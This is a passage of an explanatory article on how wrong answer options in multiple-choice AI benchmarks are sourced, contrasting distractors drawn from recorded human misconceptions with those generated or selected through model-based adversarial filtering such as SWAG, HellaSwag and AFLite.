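# Human-derived and model-derived distractors in AI benchmarks

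## Where the wrong answers in a test come from

A multiple-choice question has one correct answer and several wrong ones. Test writers call the wrong ones distractors because they are meant to draw away test-takers who do not know the answer. Schools and examination boards have long used the format, and AI researchers now use it to test language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The researchers assemble a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers), give it to several models and compare the percentage each answers correctly.

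Benchmark builders can take distractors from mistakes that people or language models make. They can also test the finished questions on a model and discard the ones it answers correctly. These choices affect what a score on the benchmark means, and researchers disagree about which are best.

### One sum and its four answers

The unit of a test is the item: one question together with its answer options. Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), in *FoundationalASSIST*, a dataset of school pupils' answers to mathematics problems, illustrate the workings of an item with the sum 1/2 + 1/3 and the options 5/6, 2/5 and 1/5. Add a fourth option, 7/8, to bring the item up to the usual number:

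What is 1/2 + 1/3?
(A) 2/5  (B) 5/6  (C) 1/5  (D) 7/8

The key is the option that the test's author marks as correct. Here it is 5/6, because 1/2 + 1/3 = 3/6 + 2/6. Sometimes an author marks the wrong option, and the item is then miskeyed. The other three options here are the distractors, which vary in quality.

A pupil who answers 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3 has added the tops (1 + 1) and then the bottoms (2 + 3). Jones, in *What are the common mistakes when adding fractions?*, reports on trials that the British test developer NFER ran with a large, nationally representative sample of ten- and eleven-year-olds. A common wrong answer to 2/3 + 1/6 was 3/9, where the correct answer is 5/6. Some weaker pupils added the bottoms even when they were the same, and so gave 6/14 instead of 6/7. Gabriel, Coché and colleagues (2013), in *A componential view of children's difficulties in learning fractions*, say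 the mistake arises because pupils often treat the top and the bottom as separate whole numbers and apply whole-number rules to each.

That belief is a misconception, meaning a false belief or faulty procedure that repeatedly produces the same wrong answer. This regularity is useful to a test writer because someone who knows the rule a pupil is following can predict the pupil's answer to a sum the pupil has never seen. For example, the pupil will answer 2/6 for 1/4 + 1/2.

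Olivier (1989) argues in *Handling Pupils' Misconceptions* that most misconceptions begin as correct learning, which the pupil then applies to cases where it fails. Adding numerators and denominators fits this pattern, because it is correct for some ratios. A basketball player who scores with one shot out of two, and later with one out of three, has scored with two out of five. But the same method gives the wrong answer when 1/2 and 1/3 are numbers to be added. *Sharing a unit, measuring a length* (2026), an analysis of how to teach fractions, points out that 2/5 is less than 1/2, so the supposed total is smaller than one of the numbers added.

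A pupil who correctly converts to 3/6 + 2/6 but then writes 4/6 through inattention has made a slip. Olivier describes slips as sporadic, careless mistakes that both experts and beginners make and easily correct once they notice them. The pupil who slipped will probably get the next sum right, while the pupil who adds tops and bottoms will probably repeat the mistake. Slips are of little use to a test writer because nobody can predict which one a test-taker will make.

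This leaves 1/5 and 7/8. Worden and colleagues call 1/5 "less interpretable" than 2/5. A pupil could reach it by leaving the 1 on top alone and adding the 2 and the 3, but being able to imagine that error isn't evidence that pupils make it. When a distractor has no known error behind it, better records could still reveal one. It is hard even to imagine an error that would produce 7/8, which just fills a slot in the list of answers.

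A competition item that Olivier discusses shows how much the difference matters to the person reading the results. Pupils had to pick the largest of 0.62, 0.234, 0.4, 0.31 and 0.532, and 38% chose the key, 0.62. Another 29% chose 0.532, as pupils would if they read decimals as whole numbers and so took the longest to be the largest. A further 25% chose 0.4, as they would if they reasoned that tenths are bigger than hundredths and so took the shortest to be the largest. Each of these two distractors points to a particular false rule that a teacher could then address. At most 8% chose 0.234 or 0.31, so those distractors were of little use.

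The choice of numbers also matters, because a distractor built on a misconception works only when the misconception leads to a wrong option. If the item had been a choice between 0.4 and 0.32, a pupil who believes that the shortest decimal is the biggest would have chosen 0.4 and earned the mark.

### Who supplies the options, and which items stay

The builders of a multiple-choice test have to supply the wrong options and choose which finished items to keep. These are separate decisions, though people often treat them as one. A person or a model can make either decision, regardless of which makes the other.

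The most laborious way to get wrong answers is to collect ones that people have actually given. A benchmark builder can pose the question without options and use the most common wrong answers, or consult records such as those of Worden and colleagues, which show the wrong option each pupil selected. Asking an experienced teacher which mistakes to expect takes less work. This is close to ordinary practice in testing. The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, an American testing organisation, notes that question writers often use distractors that represent common mistakes or misinformation. The method that takes the least work is to give a language model the question and the correct answer and have it write the wrong ones.

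A distractor is human-derived when it comes from errors that people have been recorded making or are known to make. It is model-derived when a language model wrote it, or when the builder kept it because a model tended to choose it. An option's text does not always reveal which kind it is. *Automated Distractor and Feedback Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via In-context Learning* (2023) prints human-written and model-written distractors for the same items. For writing 0.6 as a fraction in its simplest form, the human-written distractors were 6/10, 60/100 and 1/6, and the model's were 6/10, 5/3 and 10/6. Both lists contain 6/10, the answer of someone who converts correctly but forgets to simplify. For the next multiple of 7 after 7, the lists do not overlap: the human-written distractors were 8, 49 and 1, and the model's were 7, 21 and 28.

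The wrong option to which a model is most drawn is the one it gives the highest probability. A builder might begin with a dozen wrong answers to the fraction sum, from any source, and keep the three to which some model is most drawn. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) describes two ways to measure the probabilities. In one, the experimenter gives the model the question with its options lettered A to D and reads off the probability of each letter. In the other, the experimenter gives the model only the question and computes how probable the text of each option is as an answer, averaging over its tokens (the fragments of words in which models process text) so that length does not affect the comparison. The wrong option with the highest probability need not be the one that most people would pick.

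An editor can decide which items stay in the conventional way, by removing those that are ambiguous or miskeyed, or a model can decide. Adversarial filtering means keeping only the items or distractors on which a chosen model, called the target model, fails. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, call it the adversary model. They distinguish filtering, which works on existing items, from a procedure in which people write new items while a model answers them on the spot, and earn a reward for items the model gets wrong. In that procedure, the model's failures shape the items as they are written.

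Suppose a builder filters the fraction item against a target model that always gives the correct answer, 5/6. The builder removes the item, and with it the well-founded distractor 2/5, even if many ten-year-olds would have chosen that answer. If the model instead gets the item wrong, the item stays with all its options unchanged, including the idle 7/8. Filtering whole items changes which items are in the test but doesn't improve the distractors inside them.

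The table sets out the cases that result.

| Case | What the builder decides | How it works | What happens to the fraction item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human error | Supply of options | The builder uses wrong answers that people have actually given | 2/5 goes in because pupils gave it |
| Error an expert anticipates | Supply of options | A teacher or specialist lists the mistakes to expect | 2/5 goes in because a teacher expects it |
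| Option a language model writes | Supply of options | The model receives the question and the key, and writes wrong answers | The model may write 2/5, or 7/8 |
| Option a model chose | Which options stay | The builder keeps the wrong options to which a model is most drawn | 1/5 stays if the model favours it, whatever pupils do |
| Item a model failed | Which items stay | The builder drops every item that the target model answers correctly | All four options stay, or the whole item goes |

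Real benchmarks mix these cases. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that they expected some people to answer falsely, many of them about popular myths. They filtered 437 of these against GPT-3, an OpenAI language model of the time, and left the other 380 unfiltered. Models had a larger role in SWAG and HellaSwag, two tests of common sense. Phang and colleagues describe how text-generating models produced wrong options for these tests and other models filtered out the easy items. Knowing that a benchmark is "adversarial", or that people wrote it, is therefore of little use on its own without knowing how its builders produced and filtered the items.

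### What a score counts

The score on a multiple-choice benchmark is the share of items on which the test-taker picks the key over the particular distractors offered. This can differ greatly from the share of the subject that the test-taker knows, although it is natural to read the score that way.

A test question asks for 1/2 + 1/3 and offers the options 5/6, 2/5, 1/5 and 7/8. A pupil who adds the numerators and adds the denominators will choose 2/5 and get no mark. If 3/7 replaces 2/5, this pupil won't find their answer among the options, and a blind guess would have a one in four chance of earning the mark. Another pupil can't add fractions but sees that the sum must be more than 1/2. With the original options, this pupil rules out 2/5 and 1/5 and guesses between 5/6 and 7/8, with a one in two chance of the mark. If 3/7 replaces 7/8, the pupil can find the correct answer by elimination,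 because 3/7 is also below 1/2.

Over a hundred items of this kind, the pupil with the misconception would score 0 with one set of distractors and about 25 with the other. The pupil who can only estimate would score about 50 or 100. The questions, the keys and the pupils' knowledge of addition are the same in both versions. The estimating pupil scores higher with either set, but the gap between the two pupils changes. Other distractors could change the order too. If 5/6 were offered with three wrong values that all lie between 1/2 and 1, both pupils would have to guess.

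As with the pupils, a distractor based on a common human mistake does not lower a language model's score if the model does not make that mistake. A distractor that fooled last year's model may not fool this year's, or it may expose a weakness that the two share. Two teams could therefore start with identical questions and answer keys, get their wrong options from different sources, and publish different scores for the same models without either team having made an error.

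Those who favour human-derived distractors want a wrong answer that stands for an identifiable mistake. Those who favour model-derived ones want items that are still hard for the systems under test, many of which have outgrown the older benchmarks. A hybrid approach has a language model imitate human error, in the hope of getting recognisable mistakes at a model's speed and price. The views part on four questions:

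- Does a benchmark filtered against one model treat the other models fairly?
- Which weaknesses does each kind of distractor bring to light, and which does it miss?
- How long does an item stay useful as models improve and as published items find their way into their training data?
- Should the wrong option that a model picks help to explain its failure, or is it enough that the item helps to rank the models?

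## The case for wrong answers taken from human error

The first argument for human-derived distractors is that human errors don't depend on which models exist. Some pupils work out 1/2 + 1/3 by adding the numerators and adding the denominators, which gives 2/5. Pupils made this mistake long before there were language models, and they will keep making it whichever models are released. If a benchmark builder instead offered 1/5 because a particular model favoured it, the next version of that model might not favour the same answer.

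The next premise is that a wrong choice can suggest what mistake was made. An examiner who sees a choice of 2/5 can form a hypothesis about the mistake and test it with another sum, but a choice of 7/8 suggests no particular mistake. People can also take the same test, so an examiner can compare a model's score with a human score and, more usefully, see whether the model tends to choose the same wrong options as people.

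This matters little for AI unless models have some tendency to make human mistakes. There is reason to expect that they do, because people write down their false beliefs along with their true ones, and a model that learns to predict their text well should pick up both. If so, a list of common human errors is also a list of likely model errors, and a benchmark builder can compile it without testing any model.

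### Records of pupils' mistakes

Eedi, an online mathematics platform for schools, builds its tests from what it calls diagnostic questions. Wang, Lamb and colleagues (2020), in *Instructions and Guide for Diagnostic Questions*, define these as four-option items whose author picks each wrong answer to reveal a common misconception, so that teachers "are not left to guess why" a pupil went wrong. Their guide accompanied a competition that provided over 17 million recorded answers from Eedi for training. Teachers had written the questions, which varied in quality. Nobody had yet labelled the options with the misconceptions behind them, and some options might be so obviously wrong that no pupil would choose them.

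Eedi later labelled distractors with misconceptions, and its *What do 4 million students' responses tell us about mathematical understanding?* describes 12,000 questions with 36,000 distractors labelled this way. One item tests two-digit subtraction, and its distractors can be illustrated with 52 − 18, which equals 34. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger answers 46, a pupil who reads the minus sign as a plus answers 70, and a pupil who borrows a ten but forgets to reduce the tens column answers 44. Eedi also found the smaller-from-larger error in items on decimals, column subtraction and standard form. Several items can therefore test for the same misconception, and a pupil's answers across them can strengthen or weaken the diagnosis.

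Eedi's *From Wrong Answers to Real Insights* reports that labelling by hand was slow and inconsistent, so Eedi ran a contest for programs that could match distractors to misconceptions. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) describes the contest data as 1,857 questions and 2,587 misconceptions, with expert educators writing both the wrong options and the labels. Each label is therefore an expert's judgement of why a pupil would choose an option, and the expert may be wrong about any particular pupil. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) counts 8,117 misconceptions in a public map of Eedi's data and finds that 94% of the map's 2,258 skills are each linked to at least two misconceptions. These links do not give the probability that a particular misconception led to a pupil's answer.

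Pupils' own explanations are better evidence of that. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) uses 20,964 Eedi responses in which pupils explained their answers and experts judged the reasoning. In 60%, both the answer and the reasoning were sound. In 38%, the answer was wrong and the experts identified a misconception, and in 2%, flawed reasoning led to the right answer. These three groups include every response, and none covers wrong answers that came from a slip or a guess, so the data cannot show how common such answers are. The responses also cover only 15 questions.

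A simpler check is whether anyone chooses the wrong option. *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models* (2024) uses about 1,400 Eedi items that come with the share of pupils who chose each option, based on an average of about 4,000 responses per item. An editor with such figures can replace an option that nobody chooses.

A builder can also turn recorded errors into distractors without an expert. Braam, van der Velde and van Rijn, in *Generating Competitive Distractors from Student Error Data*, started from more than 12 million answers that pupils at Dutch secondary schools had typed while practising German vocabulary. They kept wrong answers spelled similarly to the correct one, then removed any containing a three-letter sequence unknown in German, since this suggests a typo rather than a mistaken idea of the spelling. They used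 the most frequent remaining errors as distractors. The method produced 4,118 distractors for 2,059 vocabulary items. All but 2.38% were pupils' own errors, and the rest came from a program that imitates common misspellings. Braam and colleagues have not yet tested how often pupils choose these distractors.

All this concerns pupils. Liu and colleagues tested whether models make the same errors, using 3,202 four-option questions in six subjects, each question answered by at least 50 students. When Llama and Qwen models of various sizes saw lettered options and answered wrongly, they picked the distractor that students had chosen most often 49% to 59% of the time. Random choice among the three distractors would give 33%. This shows some overlap, but the models need not have absorbed students' beliefs, because an option that closely resembles the key could attract both groups.

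When Liu and colleagues instead measured the probability that models assigned to each answer's text without showing the other options, the figure dropped to between 39% and 44%. This counts against the premise that models absorb human error, since a model that had learned a common mistake from text should assign the wording of that mistake a high probability. The result isn't decisive, because the measure also depends on how ordinary an option's wording is.

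### How TruthfulQA turned myths into options

TruthfulQA applies the same reasoning to beliefs about the world. Lin and colleagues wrote its 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracies. Most are a single sentence, and the median length is nine words.

Lin and colleagues were looking for imitative falsehoods, which they define as false answers with high likelihood on the model's training distribution (roughly, the kind of text from which the model learned). For example, GPT-3 wrote that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis. People often write this, and the model learned to predict what people write, so its training may have worked exactly as designed. GPT-3 made a different kind of error when it gave 1241 × 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643, because it had not learned to multiply reliably.

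TruthfulQA has 437 filtered questions and 380 unfiltered ones. For the filtered group, the researchers tested each candidate question several times on the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. They then used this experience to write the unfiltered questions. The wrong answers in both groups are human-derived.

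Each question has a set of true reference answers and a set of false ones. For the question of where Walt Disney's body is, the true answers include that it was cremated and that it is in Forest Lawn Memorial Park. Lin and colleagues took true answers from Wikipedia or another listed source and added variations. For the false answers, they also searched the internet for misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories about the subject. They found claims that Disney's body is frozen, that it is in suspended animation, and that it is under Disneyland or a Pirates of the Caribbean ride.

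These reference answers then became the options in a multiple-choice version. The experimenter computes how likely the model is to produce each answer and scores the question as

likelihood of all true answers ÷ likelihood of all true and false answers.

If the true answers to a question have a total likelihood of 0.02 and the false ones 0.06, the model scores 0.02 ÷ 0.08, or 25%. A common variant offers one true answer with four or five false ones. Many of the false answers were paraphrases of one another, which left a shortcut. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* later tried to remove this shortcut with a two-option version, for which the benchmark's creators hand-picked a wrong answer that expressed the intended myth.

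But multiple choice was the secondary task. In the main task, models wrote their own answers and human judges marked them. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed. Judges marked separately whether the answer was informative.

The best model in 2021 was the largest GPT-3, prompted to avoid common myths and to decline to comment unless it was certain. It gave true answers to 58% of the questions, while a human participant gave true answers to 94%. Many of the model's true answers were refusals to comment, so only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's. With the standard prompt, which did not warn about myths, the same model gave true answers to 20% of the questions.

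The human figure of 94% comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. It shows that a reasonably careful reader can find the right answers, but not how many people believe the myths. TruthfulQA has no records like Eedi's of how many pupils chose each option. The participant also wrote answers freely, so 94% is not a human score on the multiple-choice version. People could take the same test as the models, as the case for human-derived distractors requires, but hardly anyone did.

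### Why larger models were expected to do worse

Lin and colleagues predicted that larger models would produce more imitative falsehoods. A larger model generally predicts its training text more accurately, so it should make fewer errors that come from poor learning, such as the botched multiplication. But suppose that 60% of the passages on what happens when you smash a mirror mention seven years of bad luck. A weak model may have missed the pattern and produce something vague. A model that has learned the text perfectly gives the superstition a probability of 60%, and repeats it every time if it always writes the most probable answer. The models in the experiments came close to doing this, because they chose the most probable continuation at each step.

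GPT-3's answers to the mirror question matched the prediction. The smallest version's answer was only that you smash a mirror, while the largest version's was that you get seven years of bad luck. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-3's share of true answers fell from 37% to 32%, 24% and 20% as the model grew from 350 million parameters to 175 billion. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of models similar to GPT-3, the share was 44% for the smallest model and 27% for the largest.

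Part of the decline in truthfulness occurred because small models often gave empty answers, which counted as true. The largest GPT-3 model was no worse than the smallest at supplying true information, since 18% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 14% for the smallest. It gave far fewer empty answers, and mostly gave false ones in their place. But empty answers don't explain the whole decline, because models can't avoid the question in the multiple-choice version, and the largest GPT-Neo/J was still 12% less truthful than the smallest. No model did significantly better than random guessing in that version.

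Lin and colleagues had kept questions that GPT-3 failed, but it could have failed some of them for reasons other than imitation, such as unusual phrasing. They made three checks to test this possibility.

TruthfulQA reports results for GPT-Neo/J, which played no part in the filtering. Its largest version also did worse than its smallest, and the same was true of both GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J on the 380 unfiltered questions. Two models that learned from similar text should repeat similar myths, but they are less likely to share a difficulty with one odd phrase. GPT-Neo/J is a close relative of GPT-3, though, and could share some of its other weaknesses. UnifiedQA is a more independent case because its design and training are different. Its largest version was also less truthful than its smallest, but only by four percentage points (54% against 58%).

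Each matched control changed one to three words of a question, keeping its form but removing the myth. For example, a question about where fortune cookies originated became one about chocolate chip cookies. GPT-3 wrongly answered China to the first and correctly answered the United States to the second. On the controls, larger models were more truthful in every model family. This is the most informative of the checks because odd phrasing should have caused errors in both versions.

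The last check used paraphrased questions, which a program wrote and Lin and colleagues edited. GPT-3's answers to both wordings of the goldfish question included the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory, and scores over the whole set changed little.

Phrasing is therefore a poor explanation for most of the failures. Lin and colleagues concede that weaknesses related to the questions' meaning are harder to rule out. The checks also don't measure the defining property of an imitative falsehood, because none of them counts how often each myth occurs in the training text. The prediction concerns only models that do nothing but imitate. Developers can train a model further to be truthful, and in later models the trend with size seems to have reversed even without such training.

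### Whose errors, and which ones

Lin and colleagues chose the myths themselves, and some of their choices are open to challenge. They judge every answer by whether it is literally true, so a model errs if it says that broomsticks can be used for flying, though few adults believe they can. GPT-3 answered yes to "Are you a human?", which fits the definition of an imitative falsehood but doesn't reflect a human error, because the people who write "yes" are right.

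In reply, Lin and colleagues can cite the source they attached to each question and an outside check. A validator saw 100 questions, each with one true and one false answer, and disagreed with the researchers' marking on 7%. After this check and the human participant's test, they revised 43 questions. They also separated fiction, proverbs, myths and subjective questions from the practical categories, and the models did poorly on the practical ones as well. This evidence supports the marking of the answers, but it does not make the 817 questions a representative sample of human error, and a different selection could give different scores. A benchmark builder who surveyed people and used their most common false answers would have a better defence, because the responses would determine which myths were included.

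The errors collected would depend on where the respondents came from, however, and the myths in TruthfulQA come largely from the English-speaking world. Aula-Blasco, Falcão and colleagues (2025), in *VeritasQA*, call TruthfulQA "strongly English-centric". According to Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, an earlier analysis classed only 288 of its questions as universal and the other 529 as dependent on time or context. *Uhura* (2024), a benchmark in African languages, gives examples of questions that translate badly, such as what happens if you fly the US flag at night and what the British slang word "chav" originally stood for.

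Some translators keep the foreign setting on purpose. *KatotohananQA* (2025), a Filipino version with 790 questions, does this to preserve the questions' original meaning. Calvo Figueras and colleagues did the same for Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish so that models would get identical questions in every language. As a result, an item may no longer match any error its new readers make. One question concerns the false belief that "coma" began as an English acronym, and the translators had to specify "in English" for it to make sense.

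Other myths carry over between languages. When Calvo Figueras and colleagues asked in Basque what happens if you cut an earthworm in half, all the models without chat training replied that it becomes two worms. Across the six chat-trained models they tested, average truthfulness was 76.5% in English, 72.2% in Spanish and 55.1% in Basque. The researchers describe the differences between languages as smaller than they had expected, but the 21-point gap between English and Basque is substantial. Because the questions kept the same content, these figures measure how well models handle familiar Anglo-American myths in other languages. They are weak evidence of how models handle myths that circulate mainly among Basque speakers.

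VeritasQA instead uses 353 questions, 288 of them from TruthfulQA, about misconceptions that are not tied to a country or a recent event. This addresses much of the cultural objection but makes the test easier. Calvo Figueras and colleagues found that every chat-trained model did substantially better on the universal questions, with some close to 90%. They prefer questions with local content and regular updates. Such questions would best fit the original argument, which starts from errors that particular people make, but builders would have to gather new evidence for each place and could no longer compare scores directly.

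How much errors differ between groups of learners varies by subject. Eedi found that each mathematical misconception was about equally common among girls and boys, and among pupils who were and were not registered for free school meals. Vocabulary errors probably differ more. Braam and colleagues expect French and German speakers to make different mistakes with the English word "league", because French has the similar word "ligue".

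Models make some errors that people do not, and these will be missing from human-derived distractors whichever population supplies them. GPT-3, for example, gave 14812 as the answer to 1241 × 123. A person can reject that answer by rounding down to 1200 × 100, which shows that the product must exceed 100,000. If an item's only wrong options were ones that pupils give, a model that would otherwise write 14812 would have to choose something else, and the examiner would learn nothing about its actual mistake.

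TruthfulQA's main task avoids some of this because the models write their own answers. The judges found a close match among the prepared true and false answers for about 80% of the answers they marked from the models of 2021. Another 19% or so were tautologies, contradictions or nonsense, which did not resemble any human belief, true or false.

A defender of human-derived distractors can accept this and still think imitative falsehoods deserve their own test. A reader who has already heard a myth is more likely to believe a model that repeats it than one that writes nonsense, so these errors may do more harm than stranger ones. That is a good reason to test for them, but a high score wouldn't show whether a model makes other kinds of error. Lin and colleagues warn that a model that does well on TruthfulQA may not be as truthful on other kinds of task.

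## The case for wrong answers taken from model failures

People's recorded mistakes are unlikely to include an answer like GPT-3's 14812, so a benchmark builder who wants such errors in a test has to get them from models. For a benchmark meant to find where models fail, their past failures are the most direct evidence.

Defenders also argue that people who write test material leave shortcuts in it. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, examined SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the test-taker has to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair answered correctly 72% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. It couldn't compare the sentences, so the wording of the second one must have contained clues to the answer.

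In *WinoGrande*, a test of common sense, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suggest that such clues arise because writers repeat the same strategies without noticing. One of their examples is an older item that says the lions ate the zebras because "they" are predators, and asks who "they" are. The word "predators" appears with lions much more often than with zebras, so a model can answer from the association alone. Other clues are patterns that show up only across thousands of items, so a program trained on all the items will pick up clues that an editor reading one item at a time will miss.

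This evidence comes mostly from people who were paid to invent sentences in bulk. Recorded errors, such as pupils' wrong answers to sums, may carry fewer clues of this kind because nobody invented them as options. But TruthfulQA's paraphrased myths show that a benchmark can contain a shortcut even when its wrong answers are based on real false beliefs.

A test also needs room for scores to rise. MMLU, a widely used set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, had run out of room by 2024. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), who built a harder successor called *MMLU-Pro*, report that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023 and that most leading models a year later scored between 86% and 87%. GPT-4o beat GPT-4-Turbo by one percentage point on MMLU and by nine on MMLU-Pro. Keeping only questions that current models get wrong guarantees room for improvement at the start.

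Finally, model errors are easier to collect than human ones. Eedi needed millions of pupils' answers to learn which distractors work, whereas a benchmark builder can run a new model over a pool of candidate distractors as soon as the model is released.

### Filtering the endings in SWAG and HellaSwag

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced adversarial filtering as a way to choose distractors. Each of SWAG's 113,000 questions describes a moment in a video and asks what happens next. In one, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano, and the key is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. The keys come from real captions. For the wrong endings, a small language model wrote 1,023 candidates per question, and the filter had to reduce these to nine. It works as a loop:

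1. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% held out.
2. Train a classifier, called the discriminator, on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In each held-out question, find the easy wrong endings, which are those that the discriminator scores below the real one.
4. Replace two of the easy endings with unused candidates that the discriminator scores higher.
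5. Make a new random split and repeat until the discriminator's accuracy stops falling.

Suppose the discriminator gives the real piano ending a score of 0.7 and a generated ending about a sister's doll a score of 0.2. The doll ending is too easy to rule out, so an unused candidate with a score of 0.6 can replace it, which shrinks the real ending's margin from 0.5 to 0.1. The random splits ensure that the discriminator only scores questions it was not trained on.

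SWAG's discriminator combined four simple models that used only stylistic features, such as the length of an ending, how predictable its wording was and which common words it used. Zellers and colleagues wanted to remove stylistic clues because style should have no bearing on what happens next in a video. The discriminator's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance.

Crowd workers then saw each caption with the real ending and five generated ones, and picked the best and second-best. The builders kept a question if the real ending was one of the two picked, which happened 73.7% of the time. They dropped generated endings that a worker had rated best or called gibberish. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while models of the time got less than 60% right.

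BERT, a Google language model released soon afterwards, scored over 86% on SWAG. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT still scored 74.8% when shown only the four endings, without the description. Like human writers, the program that wrote the wrong endings had left shortcuts, which SWAG's simple discriminator had missed.

Even with BERT itself as the discriminator, BERT's accuracy on SWAG's old endings never fell below about 75%. It fell below 30% when GPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote the endings instead. A filter can only select from the candidates it is given, and SWAG's generator had produced too few that could pass for human writing.

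HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, to filter them. It also added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, to vary the length of the endings. Filtering lowered BERT's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, but only to 40% with two sentences and 50% with three, because a longer text gives GPT more chances to make a mistake that BERT can detect.

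People also need mistakes to detect, which limits how short the endings can usefully be. Before any human checking, people found the real ending for only 60% of the video captions, where generated endings averaged 13 tokens, and for 93.5% of the WikiHow passages, where the two-sentence endings averaged 41 tokens. Zellers and colleagues describe a "Goldilocks" zone in which text is long enough for people to see that it is nonsense but short enough to fool the best models. The captions and articles also differ in subject, so length may not explain the whole difference.

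Workers then reviewed the captions in several rounds, and the builders replaced any generated ending that a worker found realistic. The published benchmark had 70,000 problems. People scored 95.6%. The best model, BERT-Large, scored 47.3%, even though the builders had filtered against it, and GPT scored 41.7%.

The human score is somewhat inflated, since it is the majority vote of five workers on questions kept partly because workers agreed on them. But the gap does not depend on that selection, because people were already ahead of BERT by about 35 points on the captions and 52 on WikiHow before it.

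HellaSwag also contains model errors that no list of human misconceptions would include. In one question, a man explains how to sharpen a knife on a stone. BERT-Large gave nearly all its probability to an ending in which he uses the knife to smooth the stone. Hardly anyone would believe this, and a teacher asked to anticipate mistakes would not have thought of it. Such an error may reflect a lack of common sense or only a tendency to match words.

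### AFLite and the predictability score

Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted a filter that needed no generated text, since such text introduces its own traces. Their method, AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), removes whole items from a finished set. They developed it for WinoGrande, where each item is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it.

These items are patterned on a well-known sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too large. "It" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions in such pairs, called twins, and other workers approved 53,000 of them. The researchers used 6,000 to train RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and then used it to convert each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.

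AFLite trains many weak classifiers on these embeddings. Each one sees a random part of the data and predicts the answers to the rest. An item's predictability score is

correct predictions for the item ÷ all predictions for the item,

counting only the classifiers that did not train on it. A high score counts against the item. A weak classifier can do little more than add up weighted numbers, so if it keeps getting an item right, the answer probably follows from a pattern in the data.

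In an invented example with five items, ten classifiers each train on two items and predict the other three, making 30 predictions. The filter removes at most two items per round, and only those that score at least 0.75.

| Item | Predictions | Correct | Score | After round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | Removed |
| B | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | Removed |
| C | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | Stays, because two items have already gone |
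| D | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | Stays |
| E | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | Stays |

In the second round, new classifiers train on the remaining items. If C was predictable only because it shared a pattern with A and B, the classifiers can no longer learn that pattern, and C's score might drop to 0.50. No item then reaches 0.75, so the filter stops and keeps C, D and E. Removing everything above the threshold at once would have discarded C unnecessarily.

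For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues filtered items with AFLite, using 64 classifiers each trained on 10,000 items and removing up to 500 items per round at a threshold of 0.75. This left 12,282 items. In one removed pair, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. The positive word pointed to the balls he loved and the negative word to the blocks he ignored. Filtering by counts of individual words hardly reduced the statistical difference between items with one answer and items with the other, while AFLite nearly eliminated it. People scored 94% on WinoGrande, and the best models scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how much training data they had.

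Le Bras and colleagues tested the method more widely. Their ideal filter would find the subset, above a minimum size, whose answers are hardest to predict from the embeddings. Because there are too many subsets to check, AFLite approximates this ideal by removing the most predictable items in batches.

On SNLI, filtering with AFLite reduced RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on an equally small random selection, so the smaller training set was not the main reason for the drop. Accuracy from the second sentence of each pair alone fell from 72% to 48.5%, which suggests that AFLite removed many of the clues in the wording.

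Results on HANS, a separate test designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words and phrases, also suggest that models had learned a shortcut from the removed items. On one part of HANS, RoBERTa scored 46.3% after training on a filtered third of SNLI, compared with 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 19.6% after training on a random third.

People also did worse on the filtered items, with scores falling from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues concede that the filter may remove items that are simply easy. A classifier using RoBERTa's embeddings could be right because those embeddings correctly represent the sentences' meaning, and the predictability score doesn't distinguish this from a shortcut.

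AFLite can also undo an item's design. WinoGrande's questions were written as twins, which offer the same two candidates but have opposite answers, and AFLite often removed one twin and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the questions left after filtering have no twin. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half, and objects that many of the remaining sentences no longer meet the original criteria for Winograd schemas.

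### Questions that the leading models fail

Builders can also filter questions against the strongest available models instead of weak classifiers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did this for 2,500 questions that nearly 1,000 experts wrote in over a hundred subjects. About 24% are multiple-choice, with at least five options. The rest are exact-match questions, which require the model to produce a specific word, number or expression.

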